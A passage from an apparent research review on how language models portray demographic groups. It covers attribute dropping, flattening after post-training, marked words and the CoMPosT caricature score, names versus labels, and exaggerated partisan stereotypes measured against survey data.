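of the way from perfect combination to dropping an attribute. With three attributes, the sum of all three errors was the best match in only 7.8 to 10.0% of cases. Perfect combination would have given 67.2%, and dropping attributes 6.6%. In most cases the best match was a profile with two of the three attributes, and in about a third it was a profile with one. This is the basis for the estimate that models use only one or two attributes. The method can't distinguish a model that ignores an attribute from one that gives it very little weight.

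Rennard and Xypolopoulos also fitted e_AB as a weighted sum, αe_A + βe_B. The weights added up to about 1 in every model, which they describe as a budget of one identity. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of a model's errors include its error about Americans in general, e_pop. Under perfect combination,

e_AB = e_A + e_B − e_pop

If e_pop is much larger than the errors specific to each attribute, then e_A, e_B and e_AB are all close to e_pop, and weights that add up to 1 will fit well even if the model uses both attributes. The researchers found that e_pop was large, but when they corrected the first test for it, the models were still 0.80 to 0.95 of the way to dropping an attribute. They also ran a version that uses only each subgroup's difference from the average American. In that version, the sum won 44.4% of comparisons among real people, out of a possible 49.3%, and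 9.3% for GPT-4o-mini, out of a possible 29.7%.

The models dropped some attributes more than others. Relative to each attribute's actual influence on opinion, they kept race 9.5 percentage points too rarely, religion 5.0 points too rarely and gender 12.5 points too often. GPT-4o-mini kept the attribute about 19 to 23 points too rarely for Black, Hispanic, Asian, atheist and Jewish respondents, but kept "White" 16 points too often.

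To find out whether post-training causes this, the researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B in three conditions:

1. The base model completed a document that looked like a database of survey records.
2. The post-trained model completed the same document.
3. The post-trained model received the task in its usual chat format.

Only the weights differ between the first two conditions, and only the format differs between the last two. Ziaei's comparison lacks the middle condition, so it changes both at once. The shortfall for race was already 10.8 points in the base model. Changing the weights reduced it by 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from a 3.5-point increase to a 4.7-point reduction, and changing the format had no effect. The shortfall for religion was 5.3 points in the base model and grew by 0.6 points when the weights changed and by another 0.4 when the format changed. Post-training therefore did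 not create these shortfalls, though it may have changed them by a few points.

Mistral-7B gave a similar result for race. Its result for religion is weak evidence, because the test could reliably detect only changes of at least 5.3 points and the whole shortfall was 3.6. Fuentes and Mueller found similar persistence when they measured how much expertise a model attributes to a user. Instruction tuning generally raised the scores but left most demographic groups in the same order.

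Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that simulated subgroups disagreed more than real ones, with entropy 0.26 to 0.33 bits higher, which seems to contradict Ziaei's result. The most likely reason is that they asked for the answers of 1,000 people at once, whereas Ziaei asked for one person's answer at a time. In Ziaei's test, the same kind of change raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.61 to 1.34. A model may therefore give too little or too much variety within a group depending on the request, and a finding from one format may not hold in another.

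### What a profile does before and after post-training

If post-training changes how a model uses a description, the same persona prompt should affect a base model and its assistant differently. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared eleven such pairs, plus one assistant without a base version. The models rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the intimacy of tweets and the politeness of work emails on five-point scales, with and without a profile such as "you are White". The researchers read off the probability of each rating and compared it with the ratings of real annotators from the group. Their score is

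s = 1 − ¼ Σₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ|

where Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares of the model's and the group's ratings at or below point k, for k from 1 to 4. The score is 1 for identical distributions and 0 when all the model's ratings are at one end of the scale and all the group's are at the other.

Adding a profile raised the scores of ten of the eleven base models, with an average gain of 0.014 across all eleven. Among the twelve assistants, it raised five scores, lowered five and left two unchanged, and the average effect was near zero.

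The improvement in the base models might not be real, because their predictions were nearly flat, with entropy averaging 92% of the maximum, compared with 27% for the assistants. A model that gives each of the five ratings a probability of 0.2 scores at least 0.5 whatever the group thinks, because some of its probability is always near the right answer. A confident model can score anything from 0 to 1. A profile might therefore improve a base model's score just by changing the shape of a nearly flat prediction, without bringing it closer to the group's judgement.

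Occhipinti and colleagues answered this objection with a measure that ignores spread. It credits a model only if its most likely rating is also the group's most common one. On this measure, the base models gained 0.032 on average, and ten of the eleven still improved. The assistants' gains stayed near zero. So the profiles did change the base models' most likely ratings, usually for the better.

However, a better first choice does not necessarily reflect anything about the group. Without a profile, the base models overrated offensiveness, and almost every profile lowered their ratings. Comparing two profiles removes this common shift. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated the comments 0.070 more offensive than White annotators did. Changing the profile from White to Black raised the base models' ratings by 0.075 and the assistants' by 0.106, so the base models were closer. On intimacy,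 the difference was 0.043 for people, 0.047 for the assistants and 0.019 for the base models, so the assistants were closer. On politeness, both kinds of model moved in the wrong direction. These differences are not clear evidence that base models contain more information about the groups.

Profiles helped base models match every group, but their average effect on assistants was near zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. With profiles, assistants matched White, male and college-educated annotators better, but Asian, female and Black annotators less well. The largest average loss was 0.033, for Black annotators. On offensiveness ratings, the loss was 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women. Assistants tended to rate comments as more offensive when given a profile, even for women, whose real ratings were almost the same as men's.

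The split between groups depends partly on how the prompt is worded. When the researchers put the same attributes into an imaginary interview, the profile made assistants worse for all sixteen groups, while the base models still improved for all of them. The evidence is therefore stronger for the loss for Black annotators than for the gain for White annotators. As in Ziaei's study, only the assistants received the prompt in a chat template, so they differed from the base models in prompt format as well as weights.

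Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, made a similar comparison with six pairs of Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 models. They asked the models what percentage of women would find a comment toxic and compared the estimates with women's own ratings of 120 comments. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, post-training cut the variance of repeated estimates from about 0.033 to 0.001, which means the typical deviation fell from 18 percentage points to about 3. But the average error, ignoring its sign, rose from 0.9 to 9.8 points. In the largest Ministral model, the variance fell to a sixteenth and the average error rose from 1.7 to 9.2 points.

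The base models' small average errors may make them look more accurate than they are, because an estimate that is too high for one comment cancels one that is too low for another. The post-trained models were more accurate overall when they gave a single estimate. The variance measures how much a model's answers change when it is asked again, not how much the women it simulates differ from one another. The matched comparison covers only women, so it can't show whether post-training shifts estimates more for some groups than for others.

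### Possible reasons for the unequal loss

The simplest explanation is that post-training treats every group the same but amplifies differences already in the base model. Suppose a base model divides its probability 50:50 between two answers for one group and 70:30 for another. If post-training squares the probabilities and rescales them, as typicality bias might, the first group stays at 50:50 but the second moves to 84:16. This can't explain Ziaei's gap, which appeared in the models' most likely answers, but it could contribute to homogeneity bias in stories that a model samples at random. Researchers could test this explanation by sharpening a base model's probabilities equally for every group and checking whether the results resemble those of the post-trained model.

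Ziaei suggests that the model had seen less text about non-Western countries but did not measure this. Scarce data can't be the whole explanation if the base model really had no gap. It could still matter once post-training makes the model settle on the best answer for each person, because a model trained on little text about Nigeria has little basis for giving two Nigerians different answers.

Amin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. In all sixteen models they tested, errors grew as the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But several models predicted young men without a college education more accurately than young people in general, so a smaller group is not always harder to predict. These tests measured error, not variety, and used a group's size as a stand-in for the amount of text about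 it. With an open corpus, researchers could count the text about each country and compare it with the variety lost in post-training.

Cautious training about sensitive subjects probably explains why some answers are uniform, but not the gap between countries. One of Ziaei's questions is whether it is ever justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The survey-trained Tulu model answered "never" for all 1,544 people, and GPT-4o did the same for everyone it played, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. The spread on this question fell to zero in every country, which lowers the average spread for Western and non-Western countries by about the same amount.

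Amin and colleagues also mention caution as a possible reason for the larger errors after post-training, but call their evidence soft. Caution would be consistent with the assistants' tendency to rate comments as more offensive once a profile names a group. It is less consistent with the neglect of race and religion, which Rennard and Xypolopoulos found in base models, before any post-training. None of these researchers tested the explanation directly by retraining a model without its safety examples.

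The choice of raters affects how a model behaves. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained seven models with DPO on the ratings of one group at a time. Training on liberals' ratings improved the models' emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points more than training on conservatives' ratings. Keeping every rating, including those in the minority, reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's verdict. But the researchers did not measure how varied the models' portrayals of each group were. Others could rarely repeat the experiment with existing data because public preference datasets seldom include detailed information about the raters, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*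 (2026).

Raters' preferences probably didn't cause the gap in Tulu 3, which opened during SFT, before preference training began. They could have contributed only indirectly, for example if an assistant already trained on preferences had written some of the SFT examples.

That timing makes the examples a more plausible cause. Rios-Sialer, reviewing earlier research, likewise attributes the general loss of diversity to the make-up of post-training data. If most examples concern Western users, a model might learn to treat only those users as individuals. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested one version of this idea by training six assistants on World Values Survey answers from fourteen countries, with and without the American and Australian respondents. They then scored how much the answers of simulated people from different countries differed. Real people score 37.9.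 The assistants scored 17.5 to 31.2 before this training, 3.9 to 10.0 after training on all fourteen countries, and 0.5 to 10.6 after training without the United States and Australia. Leaving out those two countries made the answers more uniform in four of the six models.

American and Australian examples therefore did not cause that collapse. But the experiment concerns differences between countries, not variety within them, and it began with models that had already been through ordinary post-training. Ziaei's survey training widened the gap in Tulu 3 even though it used respondents from all twelve countries, so including a country in the examples does not guarantee that the model will portray it with variety. To test the original SFT stage, researchers would have to repeat it from the same base model with different mixes of examples and measure each country's spread before and after, using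 the same prompt format.

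## What naming a group does to the text

Even if a model has learned many ways to portray a group's members, a prompt that names the group may bring out only a few. This could happen because people mention someone's group mainly when they think it matters, so text that names a group is an unrepresentative sample of text about its members.

### Marked identities

Linguists call an identity marked if writers tend to name it and unmarked if writers tend not to. Researchers who study American English usually treat White and male as the unmarked categories.

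Suppose nonbinary people write 1,000 forum posts, 50 on each of twenty subjects, one of which is gender. They mention being nonbinary in 40 of the 50 posts about gender, but in only one of the 50 posts on each of the other subjects. Of the 59 posts that mention the identity, 40 (68%) are about gender, compared with 5% of all the posts. Two posts chosen at random from those 59 share a subject 47% of the time, compared with about 5% for two chosen from all 1,000.

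A model trained on these posts would see the word "nonbinary" mostly in discussions of gender. If a prompt began "A nonbinary person posted the following comment", the model's best prediction would be a comment about gender, and it would make that prediction repeatedly. A model that reproduced its corpus perfectly could therefore make the group look stereotypical and uniform, even though the group's own posts are neither.

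### Words that set a group apart

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, introduced a way to find what a label adds to a text without listing stereotypes in advance. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe imaginary people of a stated race and gender, then looked for words that were much more common in descriptions of a marked group than in those of an unmarked one. For a word that makes up a share m of the words about the marked group and a share u of those about the unmarked group, the score is roughly

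z = {log[m / (1 − m)] − log[u / (1 − u)]} / √(1/nₘ + 1/nᵤ)

Here nₘ and nᵤ are the number of times the word appears in each set. If "heritage" appears 60 times in 10,000 words about Asian women and 5 times in 10,000 words about White women, z is about 5.3. Words that score above 1.96 count as marked words. The full method also adds imaginary occurrences to both counts, in proportion to how common the word is overall, so that rare words don't get extreme scores.

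The models' descriptions contained more stereotypes than descriptions people wrote from the same prompts. Descriptions of women from minority groups often relied on sexualised images or on tropicalism, the portrayal of Latin America as exotic. Both models are now old, but researchers still use the method.

A marked word isn't necessarily a stereotype. A group can have many marked words because the model describes it very differently from the unmarked group, because the model keeps repeating itself, or both, and the number of marked words doesn't separate these causes. If every description of an Asian woman mentions her heritage, that word will count, but if each description gives her a different unusual hobby, no single hobby may be frequent enough to count.

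### Answers from members and from outsiders

Text that mentions a group may also come from people outside it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) points out that online text is rarely labelled with its author's race, gender or disability. A phrase such as "the Asian person" usually appears in text *about* an Asian person, and the writer may well not be Asian. The paper predicts that a model given a group label will answer more like an outsider imitating the group than like a member.

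To test this, they recruited 3,200 people in the United States. For each of sixteen identities, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 non-members answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) answered the same questions after the instruction "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America". One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Others asked for views on two political topics, such as immigration or gun regulation.

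The researchers removed explicit identity words from all the answers and used six measures to test whether the models' answers were closer to those of members or outsiders. For one measure, they found the answer in each human group that was most similar to each model answer, then compared the average distances. Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for the question about daily life and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows in how many of these comparisons the model's answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders.

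| Identity in the prompt | Daily life (of 24) | Politics (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the models were also closer to outsiders in 27 comparisons for Generation Z and 26 for women. The researchers found no such pattern when they asked for judgements about toxic messages or for positive rewordings of complaints, but the labels barely affected those answers anyway.

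The result for White people fits the theory even though "White" is normally the unmarked category, because naming an unmarked identity in a prompt makes it marked. White Americans seldom mention their own race, so much of the text that does mention it may come from others. For people with impaired vision, the researchers suggest a different reason, that others often write about them. When asked about immigration, one model playing such a person wrote that it could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

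Some of the human answers probably came from chatbots, which weakens these results. One researcher read eight sets of 100 answers and judged that a language model had written eight of the outsiders' answers for women but none of the women's own. For non-binary people, it was six of the outsiders' answers and two of the members' own. The researchers didn't report such counts for White people or people with impaired vision. They left the suspected chatbot answers in the data. A few such answers among the outsiders' could be the closest match for many of the models' answers, making the models look like outsiders even if no human outsider wrote that way. This problem affects the nearest-answer measures most. The members' and outsiders' answers also often didn't differ significantly, so a model's being closer to one set may not mean much.

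The evidence that the models' answers varied too little is more consistent. The researchers measured how many unusual words and phrases each answer contained, the average distance between the answers' embeddings, the embeddings' total variance, and how many of five answer categories appeared among 100 answers. For nearly every identity, model and measure, the models' answers varied less than those of the group's members. The two GPT models tended to use only three of the five categories. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, models repeatedly wrote complaints about people ignoring their pronouns, while one real participant wrote about being transmasculine and using both "he" and "they".

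Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to the training objective, which they say rewards the more likely output. But as the nurse example showed, pretraining rewards a model for matching its corpus, so the objective alone doesn't explain why the answers varied less than people's. Post-training or selection by the label could explain the difference. Wizard Vicuna Uncensored doesn't rule out post-training, because it was still fine-tuned. Its developers had only removed moralising answers from the fine-tuning data.

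The comparison also can't show how much of the flattening came from naming a group, because every prompt in it named one. A separate test of which kinds of persona produce the widest range of ideas did include prompts without an identity. Each set of 99 answers combined three personas, such as three generations or three star signs. Answers without any persona tended to have the narrowest range. Differences between the three personas add to the total range, so this isn't evidence that labels increase variety within a group. In three of the four models, the widest range came from random personas with details such as a cat called George, which shows that users can get varied answers without naming a demographic group.

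Labels also affected the models' tone. When GPT-4 commented on a friend's plan to move to another planet, it used openings such as "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey" when writing as a Black woman, but wrote "Hey buddy" as a White man. Reminding the models that identity is only part of a person may not help much. In a small check where four models answered a question about holidays as Black women, the reminder made little visible difference to any model's answers.

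### Measuring caricature

If a label makes a model write about the identity it names, the answer should drift away from the question. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) measured this drift in GPT-4. It defines a caricature as an output that both sets a persona apart and exaggerates the features that do so. In one example, GPT-4 wrote mainly about identity when commenting on computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, but about computers when commenting as "a person".

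The method starts with two sets of default outputs, and each set has 100 texts:

1. The default-persona outputs keep the topic but name no group: "A person posted the following comment on computers and electronics to an online forum".
2. The default-topic outputs keep the group but name no topic: "A nonbinary person posted the following comment to an online forum".

The next step is to check for individuation, which is whether the persona changes the output at all. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the nonbinary person's comments on computers from the default person's, using embeddings of 80% of the texts, and tested it on the remaining 20%. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the two sets are indistinguishable, so there would be no caricature. Higher accuracy isn't a fault by itself, since real groups may have different things to say.

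To measure exaggeration, the researchers used the marked-words statistic to find words that distinguish the two sets of default outputs. Typical words for the nonbinary persona included "gender", "identity" and "society". They averaged the embeddings of these words in context, did the same for the topic's words, and subtracted the second average from the first:

V = average(persona words) − average(topic words)

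The result is an axis that runs from the topic to the persona. Let A be the average cosine similarity between a set of texts and this axis. The exaggeration score is

E = (A_both − A_topic) / (A_persona − A_topic)

A_both is the value for the nonbinary person's comments on computers, A_topic is the value for the default person's comments on computers, and A_persona is the value for the nonbinary person's comments with no stated topic. If these values were 0.15, −0.20 and 0.30, the score would be 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7. A score of 0 means the nonbinary person's comments on computers are as close to the topic as the default person's, and a score of 1 means they are as much about being nonbinary as the comments with no stated topic.

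The researchers tested fourteen personas and the default "person". In the forum setting, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. In simulated interviews based on opinion polls, the top five were the nonbinary, Hispanic, 80-year-old, conservative and Middle Eastern personas. The personas for men and women scored lowest, and the Asian persona scored lower than the researchers expected.

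General, uncontroversial topics produced the most caricature, with health, religion and philosophy, and education among the highest. When the researchers made the topic of health more specific in five steps, ending with questions such as what had helped someone most during a dark period, the caricature scores fell. The selection account would predict this. "Health" gives the model little guidance on what to write, so the group label has a large influence, which shrinks when the question is detailed.

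The clearest evidence that GPT-4 treated some identities as marked comes from the posts it wrote without an assigned topic. In these, the nonbinary persona wrote about gender and inclusion, while the male persona wrote about his new laptop or phone. When the topic was cars, the male persona praised his Honda Civic, and the nonbinary persona explained how customising a vehicle could express identity.

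The score can also miss stereotypes in these defaults. With no topic, a woman recommended her new vacuum cleaner, which is a stereotype, but women scored low because they didn't bring up vacuum cleaners when asked about something else. The score can also become unreliable when a persona's default matches the topic. A man's default posts are already about electronics, so for a man asked about computers, the score's denominator would be close to zero and small differences could change the score enormously.

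The persona words include the labels themselves, such as "nonbinary" and "Hispanic", so a comment that opens with "As a nonbinary person" and then gives sensible advice about computers might score above zero. The score also compares the model's outputs only with each other, so it can't show whether the model exaggerates a difference that exists among real people. It doesn't measure variety either, since a hundred different comments about gender could get the same average as one comment repeated a hundred times.

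### The same essay with a different label

The effect of a label is easiest to isolate when the rest of the prompt stays the same. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B) comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half were about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. The models received each essay several times, either with no description of the student or with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White".

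The researchers used marked words to compare the feedback. With the label "Black", comments more often contained "powerful", "experience", "our" and "systemic", and less often "evidence", "claim" and "spelling". One comment suggested explaining how community service could empower the student and other young Black leaders. With "Hispanic", the models corrected the student's English more often, although the essays contained the same mistakes under every label. With "female", the models more often wrote that they loved something.

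The researchers measured the size of the effect by calculating what percentage of the feedback consisted of the twenty most distinctive words for each label, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic.

| Label, and the words counted | No label | With this label | With "White" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% |

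The label "Black" raised the share of its distinctive words by 180%. This is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the twenty words for being unusually common in the same feedback. The figures for "White" in the last column should be too low, because the researchers chose the words for being less common with "White" than with the other label. Yet "White" still raised the share of the "Black" words by 34% compared with no label. This matches Wang and colleagues' result for White people and suggests that mentioning any race makes race part of the subject.

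The specific words depended on the essay. The two assignments shared only 24 to 38% of the top words for race and gender labels, compared with 63 to 72% for labels about achievement, learning needs or motivation. Many of the other words were near-synonyms, but a label evidently doesn't add a fixed vocabulary to every text.

Another explanation for these changes, which doesn't depend on who writes about whom, is that the label works partly as a request to write about the identity. The prompt asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", and a teacher who received that request along with the student's race might assume that the race was meant to matter. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model may likewise use every detail a user provides. None of the experiments with labels separates this effect from that of the training text, though a base model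 should show much less of it.

### Other ways to mention the same group

If the label works partly as a request, its form should matter. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* tested this with five open models and fifteen combinations of race and gender. It crossed three ways of assigning a role with three ways of conveying the group. The prompt either told the model who it was ("You are a Hispanic woman"), asked it to think of such a person, or had it continue an interview in which the person had already stated their race and gender. The group was conveyed by an ordinary label, by wording like a form entry ("a person of gender 'female'"), or by a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia".

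The table shows how three of these changes affected the number of marked words. The first two columns of figures compare names and form entries with ordinary labels, and the last compares the interview with a direct instruction.

| Model | Name | Form entry | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −14.2 | −6.3 | −11.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | −5.6 | −4.3 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −18.9 | −5.1 | −15.3 |
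| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.2 | −2.1 | −6.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −4.5 | −2.9 | −3.5 |

Names and interviews also made stereotyped self-descriptions less common in every model. Fewer Black personas described themselves in terms of strength and resilience, fewer non-White personas in terms of heritage and culture, and fewer Middle Eastern personas in terms of faith. Names made the texts within each group more varied in all five models, and interviews did so significantly in three. The researchers used ten surnames per group, which could have added variety by itself, but the results were similar when they measured variety separately for each surname.

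The difference between using a label and using surnames is especially clear for Hispanic personas. When a direct instruction contained the label, 36.5% of the self-descriptions Gemma wrote for them were not in English, although the whole prompt was. When surnames such as Garcia and Rodriguez replaced the label, the rate was close to zero.

The interview result is more surprising because most of these interviews contain the same labels as the direct instructions. The label alone therefore can't explain the number of marked words. In the interview, race and gender are answers to routine questions, and the interviewer also lists the other possible answers. This may make the identity seem less central to the task. The format also resembles a survey transcript, so the model may draw on a different kind of training text.

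Even with names and interviews, a classifier could tell the groups apart with more than 90% accuracy. How strongly this suggests that the group still shaped the text depends on how the researchers balanced the test. The classifier labeled each text as belonging either to one particular group or to any of the others. With fifteen groups of equal size, a classifier that always chose "the others" would be right 93% of the time.

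### Does a name remove the cause?

Wang and colleagues suggest that names help because authors' names appear alongside online text far more often than group labels do. "Darnell Pierre" might therefore lead a model to text by Black men, on any subject, instead of text about Black men. If so, using a name avoids the selection problem. But a name may just be a weaker cue than a label. Suppose a model given a name produces a mixture of what it would write with the label and what it would write with no group mentioned. In the feedback study, an equal mixture would reduce the share of the "Black" words from 2.9% to about 2% without any change in what the model associates with Black students.

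The two explanations predict different results when researchers compare the output with real people. If names lead the model to draw on text by the group's members, its answers should become more like the members' own. If names are only weaker cues, its answers should become more like its default and should not improve on questions where the group really differs.

Wang and colleagues found some support for the first prediction. They replaced labels with eight names, two each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The Black names often brought the models' answers closer to group members' answers than labels did, though not for Black men on Llama-2. White names helped less. However, the rest of the instruction also changed, from "Speak from the perspective of" to "Speak exactly like you are". The measure also compares members only with outsiders imitating them. If those imitations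 are exaggerated, any weakening of the cue would move the model's answers away from them and make the answers look more like a member's.

Survey answers provide a better test. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, names did not reliably bring the models' answers closer to the group's real answers, but interviews did for four of the five models. For OLMo-2-7B, the best model on this task, the average distance from the real answers in interviews was 0.12 with labels and 0.14 with names. The names removed stereotypes from the self-descriptions, but they also seem to have removed information that helped the model predict opinions.

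Other studies support this. In the feedback experiment, stereotypically Black names raised the share of the "Black" words, as the label had, but less strongly and less consistently. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice seven models gave to users whose age, race or gender was indicated by a name, an explicit statement or earlier conversations. Averaged responses were strongly correlated across cues, but the most explicit cues produced the largest differences between groups. This would be expected if names and labels activate similar associations to different degrees.

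A name can also fail to convey the intended group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* used surnames such as Jeanbaptiste to indicate Black Americans, and one model described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris. This would count as reducing stereotypes about Black Americans, even though the model was no longer describing one. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) gives the example of Sameer, a Hindu name in some communities and a Muslim one in others, and notes that no name reliably indicates age or social class.

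No name reliably indicates that someone is nonbinary, the identity with the highest caricature scores. Weeber and colleagues used unisex names but acknowledged that these don't identify nonbinary people. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* used the title "Mx.", which writers rarely use unless gender is relevant, so it may be as marked as the label "nonbinary".

Leaving out a group's label can even reveal stereotypes that the label would have hidden. In an example from *ImplicitBBQ*, Llama-3.1-8B correctly declined to guess which of two people had trouble remembering things when the prompt named their groups. Post-training may have taught models to be more careful with such labels than with indirect cues, so the benchmark replaces the labels with details such as wrinkles. Names that clearly identify a group can also be enough to produce a stereotype. McKenna and Tshuma's chatbots had only South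 African names as cues, and they still put the characters with Black African names in townships.

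## Whether stereotypes exaggerate real differences or invent them

A model with a high exaggeration score on CoMPosT might be enlarging a small difference that it learned from text, or it might be describing a difference that doesn't exist. If it is enlarging a small difference, the training text could be roughly accurate, and the distortion must come from something else. If the difference doesn't exist, either the text is wrong or the model is filling a gap in what it learned.

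### Traits that are distinctive but rare

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, offer a formal account of how people exaggerate. It builds on representativeness, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A trait t is representative of a group G if it is more common there than in a comparison group −G:

R(t) = P(t | G) / P(t | −G)

According to this account, representative traits come to mind first, so people give them too much weight. Only about 17% of Floridians are over 65, but Florida differs most from the rest of the United States in that age bracket, so people think of Floridians as old. Similarly, people think of the Irish as red-haired, though only 10% of them are.

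In one version of the account, people multiply the true share of each trait by R(t) raised to some power, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose 90% of one group and 80% of another own a car. With a power of 1, people would believe the shares are 95% and 64%, which widens the gap from 10 points to 31. Mode collapse would instead shrink the gap in this example. Squaring and rescaling the original shares, as post-training might do, gives 99% and 94%, a gap of 5 points.

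Bordalo and colleagues tested the idea on groups with no social meaning. They showed 301 people a picture of 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 cartoon boys. For some participants, the boys wore the same colours in the same numbers. For others, the boys wore blue instead of green, which made green distinctive of the girls and blue distinctive of the boys. This raised the share of participants who mistook a group's less common colour for its more common one from 35% to 46%.

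For answers on a scale, they derive an approximation that holds when the groups are similar:

believed mean of G = (1 + γ) × true mean of G − γ × true mean of −G

If γ is 0, beliefs are accurate. If the true means are 5 and 3 and γ is 0.5, the believed means are 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 6 and 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 2, so the gap doubles from 2 to 4. In general, the believed gap is 1 + 2γ times the true gap.

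In this theory, a stereotype must start from a real difference between groups, which Bordalo and colleagues call its kernel of truth. If two groups are identical, R(t) is 1 for every trait, so no trait gets extra weight.

American survey data mostly fit this account. In 109 of 111 comparisons, people overestimated the gap between liberals and conservatives, and the average overestimate across all 111 was 0.62 scale points. When Bordalo and colleagues predicted beliefs about conservatives from the true means, the conservative mean had a weight of 0.96 and the liberal mean a weight of −0.58. These weights have the signs the account predicts but not the sizes, because a γ of 0.58 would require the conservative mean to have a weight of 1.58.

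### Republicans and Democrats

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, fitted this formula to six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B. They took ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and asked each model 20 times where the Republican and Democratic parties stand. They compared the models' placements with the average positions each party's supporters reported for themselves. The survey's respondents had also placed the parties, so the researchers could compare the models with people.

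For example, Republicans averaged 5.11 and Democrats 3.66 on a seven-point scale measuring views on whether the government should guarantee everyone a job. People placed the parties at 5.01 and 3.13, and GPT-4 placed them at 5.95 and 2.05.

The average γ on the political questions ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, compared with 0.44 for people. Jeoung and colleagues also used a questionnaire about moral values that 716 partisans had answered. The values of γ on that questionnaire ranged from −0.33 to 0.90, but there were no human placements to compare them with.

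These averages are unreliable because γ divides the error by the real gap between the parties, so a small gap produces a large γ. On women's rights, supporters' averages were only 0.27 points apart, so placing the Republicans one point too high gives a γ of nearly 4. The published averages for the political questions also reflect only where the models placed the Republicans. The average gap between the parties over all ten questions avoids both problems. The table gives this gap for people and two of the models, calculated from the reported placements.

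| | Average gap between parties | Multiple of the real gap | γ implied by the gap | Published γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' own positions | 1.07 | 1.0 | 0 | – |
| People placing the parties | 1.52 | 1.4 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.14 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.41 | 3.2 | 1.10 | 1.66 |

The order stays the same, but the exaggeration is smaller. Some of what remains may not be exaggeration, because a party may take more extreme positions than its average supporter. The survey answers also seem to come from several decades, whereas a model that receives no date probably describes the more polarised parties of recent years. The first problem also affects the human placements, but the second does not, because people placed the parties as they stood at the time.

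Models don't always exaggerate more than people do. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 partisans gave their own environmental attitudes and estimated those of a typical member of the other party. Chatbots playing partisans expressed more extreme attitudes than real partisans did, but the Republican chatbot still came much closer to real Republicans' attitudes than Democrats' estimates did.

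Two questions in Jeoung and colleagues' study help distinguish representativeness from mode collapse. On general ideology, 6 is both the most common and the most distinctive Republican answer. On defence spending, the most common Republican answer is 4, and the most distinctive is 6. Mode collapse should pull a model's answer towards 4. Instead, all four models in this comparison placed Republicans above their true average on defence spending, by 0.31 to 2.01 points, and each overstated the Republican position more on this question than on ideology. This fits representativeness, but two questions are only weak evidence.

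Post-training may add to the exaggeration. The average gap, calculated as in the table, was 1.64 points for the base version of Llama 2 70B and 2.14 for the chat version. Jeoung and colleagues treat this comparison as preliminary, and the base model was erratic. On urban unrest, for example, it placed the Democrats to the right of the Republicans.

### Warning the model about the heuristic

People can sometimes correct this kind of error once they know about it, so Jeoung and colleagues tried three prompts on the models. One explained the representativeness heuristic before asking the question. Another asked the model to give reasons. The last showed the model its first answer along with the explanation and asked for a revision. They measured the effect with

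κ = [P_model(a | Republicans) / P_model(a | Democrats)] / P(a | Republicans)

Here, *a* is the answer that most distinguishes Republicans from Democrats in the model's output, and the last term is the share of real Republicans who gave that answer. On the political questions, GPT-4's average κ fell from 115 to 27 with the explanation prompt, 33 with the reasons prompt and 25 with the revision prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's κ hardly changed, and Llama 3 8B's rose with two of the three prompts.

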